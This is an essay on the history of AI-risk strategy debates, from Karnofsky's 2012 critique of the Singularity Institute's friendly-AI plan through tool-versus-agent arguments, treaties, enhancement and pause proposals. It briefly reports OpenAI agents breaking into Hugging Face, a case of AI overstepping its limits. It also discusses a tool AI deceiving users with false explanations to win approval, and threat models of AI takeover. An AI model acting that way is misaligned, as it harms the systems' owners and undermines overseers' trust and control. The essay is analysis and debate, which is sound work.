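Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, but that the institute's theory would most likely have no effect. If it did have an effect, he expected it to make extinction more likely.

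Karnofsky's first objection was to friendly AI itself. Suppose the institute builds a superintelligence, has a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check a formal argument that its goals are friendly, and switches it on. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause at more than 90 per cent. The builders might have defined their values wrongly, or defined them correctly without seeing that they would lead to catastrophe. Even with perfect goals, the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had changed a great deal. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, which came from his view that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

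He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long argued with Yudkowsky about strategy, on the comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers publish proofs that a code is secure, and others later find that the proof is wrong or uses the wrong definition of security. This still happens after decades of practice, and Dai expected proofs of friendliness to be much harder.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, agreed that friendly AI was very hard and suggested further ways it could fail. One was that the idea might even be incoherent. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, but nothing yet shows that a mind can steadily pursue one set of preferences about the world. He thought the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative.

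Whether friendly AI research is the right response depends on what people would build otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity would have a 1 per cent chance of surviving a carelessly built superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance of surviving a careful attempt at a friendly one. If somebody is bound to build a superintelligence, taking care makes survival ten times as likely. But if people could instead build some other kind of AI that gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival, persuading them to attempt a friendly superintelligence would cut that chance to 10 per cent.

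Karnofsky thought there was such an alternative, and he modeled it on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows you the best one, and you can change the settings or ignore the advice. It isn't designed to get you to drive anywhere, so misleading you would serve no purpose. He called this kind of program a *tool*. An *agent* also calculates which action would be best, but then carries it out.

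He argued that nearly all software can run as a tool, so people should expect the same of advanced AI. The institute had discussed "oracles" that only answer questions, but he complained that it treated an oracle as an agent locked in a box. A tool would have no reason to escape. If it needed more data, it could report this and let people decide whether to collect it. A powerful tool might also help people solve the problem of friendliness, which would make the earlier theory unnecessary.

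Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds simpler in English than it would be as a program. The designer would have to make the machine understand what the user wants, predict the results of each plan, search for good plans and explain them. If the machine produces a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the answer. (They could now check the folding with AlphaFold, but that means trusting another program.) The designer might therefore tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand and like. The machine could then score well by giving them a false explanation of a plan they would otherwise reject. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a friendly agent.

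He also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without human approval. A car's stability control activates without waiting for the driver, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so people have a strong incentive to build them. Even if six teams cautiously built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky partly answered this by arguing that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and would hardly slow down to apply a theory of friendliness. He thought security measures would do more to stop such a person. But tools could make that person's work easier. Karnofsky himself described a tool and an agent as differing only in their last instruction, so anyone with a powerful tool could make it an agent by changing that instruction.

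Participants in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 discussion of strategy, disagreed about how much time a safe oracle would provide. One warned that getting from an oracle to an unfriendly AI would take little further work, while getting to a friendly one would take much more. Another replied that a working oracle would give people time to do experiments while they were still alive and knew superintelligence was possible.

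Karnofsky also doubted that theory written in 2012 would still apply when advanced AI arrived, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet. He noted that programmers often judge a program's intelligence by how well it does what they want, so friendliness might come with success. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted to train experts who could tell which research would remain useful, rather than commit to one design. Language models partly support Karnofsky's point about friendliness, since much of their usefulness comes from being helpful. But OpenAI's agents were highly capable when they attacked Hugging Face, so their capability had not made them friendly.

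Some of his complaints were only about the institute. It had few impressive endorsements, and it lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Someone could agree that the institute was a bad charity and still want other people to do the research.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. In 2012, he had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had a strong counterargument, which he guessed was the difference between tools and agents. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how he lost confidence in this guess. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI. He got the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested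 in the subject or feared seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

He then expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the book received a lot of favourable attention after it came out in 2014. He did not see any of the researchers use his argument about tools. This is fairly weak evidence against the argument, because people who had hardly thought about the subject would not have had it ready.

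His technical reason is stronger. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, he came to think it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent this way than an effective tool. His tool was also supposed to show its reasoning, but it is very hard to see how modern neural networks reach their answers. According to Open Philanthropy, he still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

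Karnofsky had also become more hopeful about projects that rely on reasoning without the chance to test and adjust. This weakens the general rule behind his objection to friendly AI, but the objection itself may still hold, because a donor can stop funding a misjudged project, while people may be unable to stop a superintelligence.

The change led Karnofsky to announce, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, would make AI risk a major priority that year. By the time of his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he was arguing that AIs might take over even if they were no smarter than people.

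### From chatbots to agents

Early chatbots were close to being tools. They produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Developers then connected the same kind of model to computers and let it carry out long tasks. By 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents at once, and Anthropic was using agents to run experiments on AI safety.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right about the incentives. Once a model can write a good program, few people want to copy its suggestions and run them by hand. The same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another, so a developer who has built a safe adviser may already have most of what a dangerous agent needs.

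Karnofsky could still be right that tools are safer. A model that could only print text for a person to read could not have broken into Hugging Face by itself. But current models are much less transparent than Google Maps. People may also approve a machine's plans without reading them, which would remove most of the protection. Most importantly, tools would protect the world only if every capable developer gave up building dangerous agents, and some would probably have to be forced to.

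### Restriction

Bill Joy made the best-known early case for restriction in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would produce things that could copy themselves and spread out of control. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research and cited the agreements against biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

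Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a treaty hard to enforce. A country loses less by giving up biological weapons, because they don't offer benefits such as cures for disease.

Muehlhauser later added that cheating would be hard to detect. Nuclear weapons need rare material and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, but he thought AI research needed only a few computers. Even if inspectors could monitor every computer, they would have to know what dangerous AI looked like before anyone had built it.

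This part of the answer is outdated, at least for now, because companies train the most capable models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a few computers. But a treaty that covered only large data centres might not work for long. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years and only two in ten. A treaty could slow this by also banning research on better algorithms, but inspectors would find that research much harder to police than data centres.

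The difficulty of enforcing a treaty also does not show that research is the better choice. If friendly AI takes 20 years to develop and a careless laboratory can build a superintelligence in 10, the research will finish too late. A treaty that delayed the laboratory by a decade could give friendly AI researchers enough time, so they may need one as much as anyone.

### Smarter people first

Another proposal was to make people more intelligent before building a superintelligence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) recalls urging the institute in 2004 to explore this. He later suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as John von Neumann. Some of them could work on friendly AI when they grew up, and people would try to delay AI until then.

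In the discussion that follows Dai's essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that more geniuses would probably speed up every kind of research. Existing geniuses mostly don't work on friendly AI, and he thinks they have done more to advance unfriendly AI.

Suppose safety research needs 20 more years and dangerous AI needs 15. If smarter people double the speed of both, safety research takes 10 years and dangerous AI takes seven and a half, so dangerous AI still comes first. Safety research can finish first only if it speeds up more than dangerous AI does. If it went three times as fast while dangerous AI went twice as fast, it would take about six years and eight months and finish first.

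Byrnes considered several reasons why safety might gain more from enhancement. One was that many researchers may be clever enough to build dangerous AI but not quite clever enough to see that they shouldn't, and enhancement would make people clever enough to see it. He found little sign of this, because intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seemed to him largely unrelated. Cleverer people would not necessarily be in charge, since millions of people are already more intelligent than some of the people who run countries and companies. Parents might one day also be able to select for a truth-seeking character, but the science does not yet exist, and he saw no reason to expect that enough of them would choose it.

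His objection is strong against enhancement alone, but Dai also proposed delaying AI. Without a delay, the children would probably grow up too late to help, so enhancement is mainly a way to use the time that a restriction might provide.

Yudkowsky had rejected putting enhancement first, but only mildly. One participant in the same discussion remembered him as thinking enhancement was good and just happening to work on friendly AI himself. The participant also recalled suggesting that someone should fund enhancement and being told that the institute was surely already doing so, though it was not.

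### Did the research do harm?

Dai makes the more serious charge that the institute should never have planned to build a friendly AI. He argues that its plan from around 2013 was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people could have known this at the time.

Other participants disagree about how much the institute intended to build the AI itself. One who had spent years around its researchers remembered them mainly trying to solve technical problems, build a field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. But in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in the institute's own basement. Karnofsky also had the impression that its staff thought they might build the first such AI, well ahead of everyone else.

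Dai gives five reasons for thinking the plan was bad.

*Untested philosophy.* A machine that acts on human values needs some account of what makes anything good. Dai thinks the institute relied too confidently on Yudkowsky's account, which most professional philosophers might reject. He thinks it's a bad idea to settle such questions on a deadline and then build the answers into an AI. One participant asked whether academic philosophers' opinions deserved so much respect. They may not, but as the same participant pointed out, being right about other people's mistakes does not make your own theory correct.

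*Problems a small team would miss.* Even if alignment was easy, a small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden problem. A careful team would therefore never have switched the machine on, which would have made the project pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. Dai's example of cryptography shows that mistakes may go unnoticed for years even in proofs that anyone can check, and a secretive team in a hurry would have had much less help finding them.

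If everything else had gone well, a few people would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world.

Most people would not have trusted the institute with this power if they had known about the plan, so the institute could have succeeded only by breaking widely accepted ethical rules.

*Encouragement to rivals.* Dai thinks the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Shane Legg learned of artificial general intelligence from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai adds that the race then made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money.

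Byrnes described his reply as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He answered the last charge by separating Yudkowsky's attempt to build a friendly AI from his warnings that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. Byrnes doubts the attempt did much to speed up the race, because DeepMind's founders probably expected the institute to fail and used very different methods. The warnings may well have brought dangerous AI closer, but they also helped create the field of alignment. Byrnes has mixed feelings about them, though by default he thinks you should tell people when their lives are at risk. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to do more to publicise the danger.

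Byrnes accepts that the other four problems are very bad but thinks they are practically unavoidable. He imagines an international project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to build a superintelligence. That project would also rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems, give a few people enormous power and endanger people who had not agreed to it. If it waited for the whole world's consent, somebody else would build the machine first. He had understood the institute's case to be that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults cannot refute that case without comparing the plan with the alternatives.

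This reply depends on Byrnes's belief that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. He thinks it will take good ideas but not much computing power, so he expects attempts to prevent it only to delay it. If it instead requires enormous data centres, governments have a better chance of stopping it, and "someone else would have done it" becomes a weaker excuse.

Dai's criticisms also apply much more to building a friendly AI than to studying how one might work. Publishing a theorem about goals doesn't give researchers power over anyone. But a theory can make builders overconfident, which was also part of Karnofsky's worry. Dai thinks it was lucky that the institute's ideas failed so clearly. If they had almost worked, he believes, the institute would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

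### The same danger, a different conclusion

The institute scaled back its plans before giving up on them. One participant in the discussion tentatively dates the change to about 2016. Until then, the institute had aimed for a friendly AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Afterwards it hoped for a more limited machine that could do one large task, a "pivotal act", to stop others from building dangerous AI. Its researchers discussed examples such as melting every advanced computer chip. Dai objects that companies would start making new chips the next day.

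By 2024 the institute had turned mainly to public communication and policy. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They want governments to monitor powerful chips, and they suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision.

Yudkowsky and Soares reached this conclusion because they no longer expect research to succeed in time. They still accept the premises about power, difference, conflict and stakes. Once research looks hopeless, greater certainty about the danger strengthens the case for a ban.

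The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The first condition makes research necessary, since scientists could hardly reach an honest consensus on safety without it. The second answers Dai's complaint about consent, which technical success could not resolve.

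In September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI development to slow down. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two depend on competitors and governments. The head of a leading laboratory was now publicly asking for a form of restriction, though he wanted a slowdown rather than a halt, and his company would go on building AI.

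Many people who want a pause think it would only buy time. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky himself thinks that preventing superintelligence forever is not feasible, and that we can hope for perhaps an extra decade or two at best. After that, people would need another plan.

The longer a ban has to last, the less likely it is to survive. Suppose a treaty has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would then have about a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, 22 per cent of lasting 50, and 5 per cent of lasting a century. Such a treaty could plausibly last long enough for a 20-year research programme, but would be very unlikely to protect people for ever. Better enforcement would improve these odds, while cheaper computing and better algorithms would worsen them.

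What people could learn during a pause depends on what it forbids. Most of the recent progress in alignment came from experiments on real models, so a ban on using them would leave researchers with little except theory. A ban only on building more powerful models would let them keep studying the faults of existing ones. But some dangerous faults may appear only in more powerful systems, and researchers would eventually have to decide whether they understood enough to build one. Dai would also use the time to improve how people think about philosophy and strategy, though he admits that nobody has an obvious way to do it.
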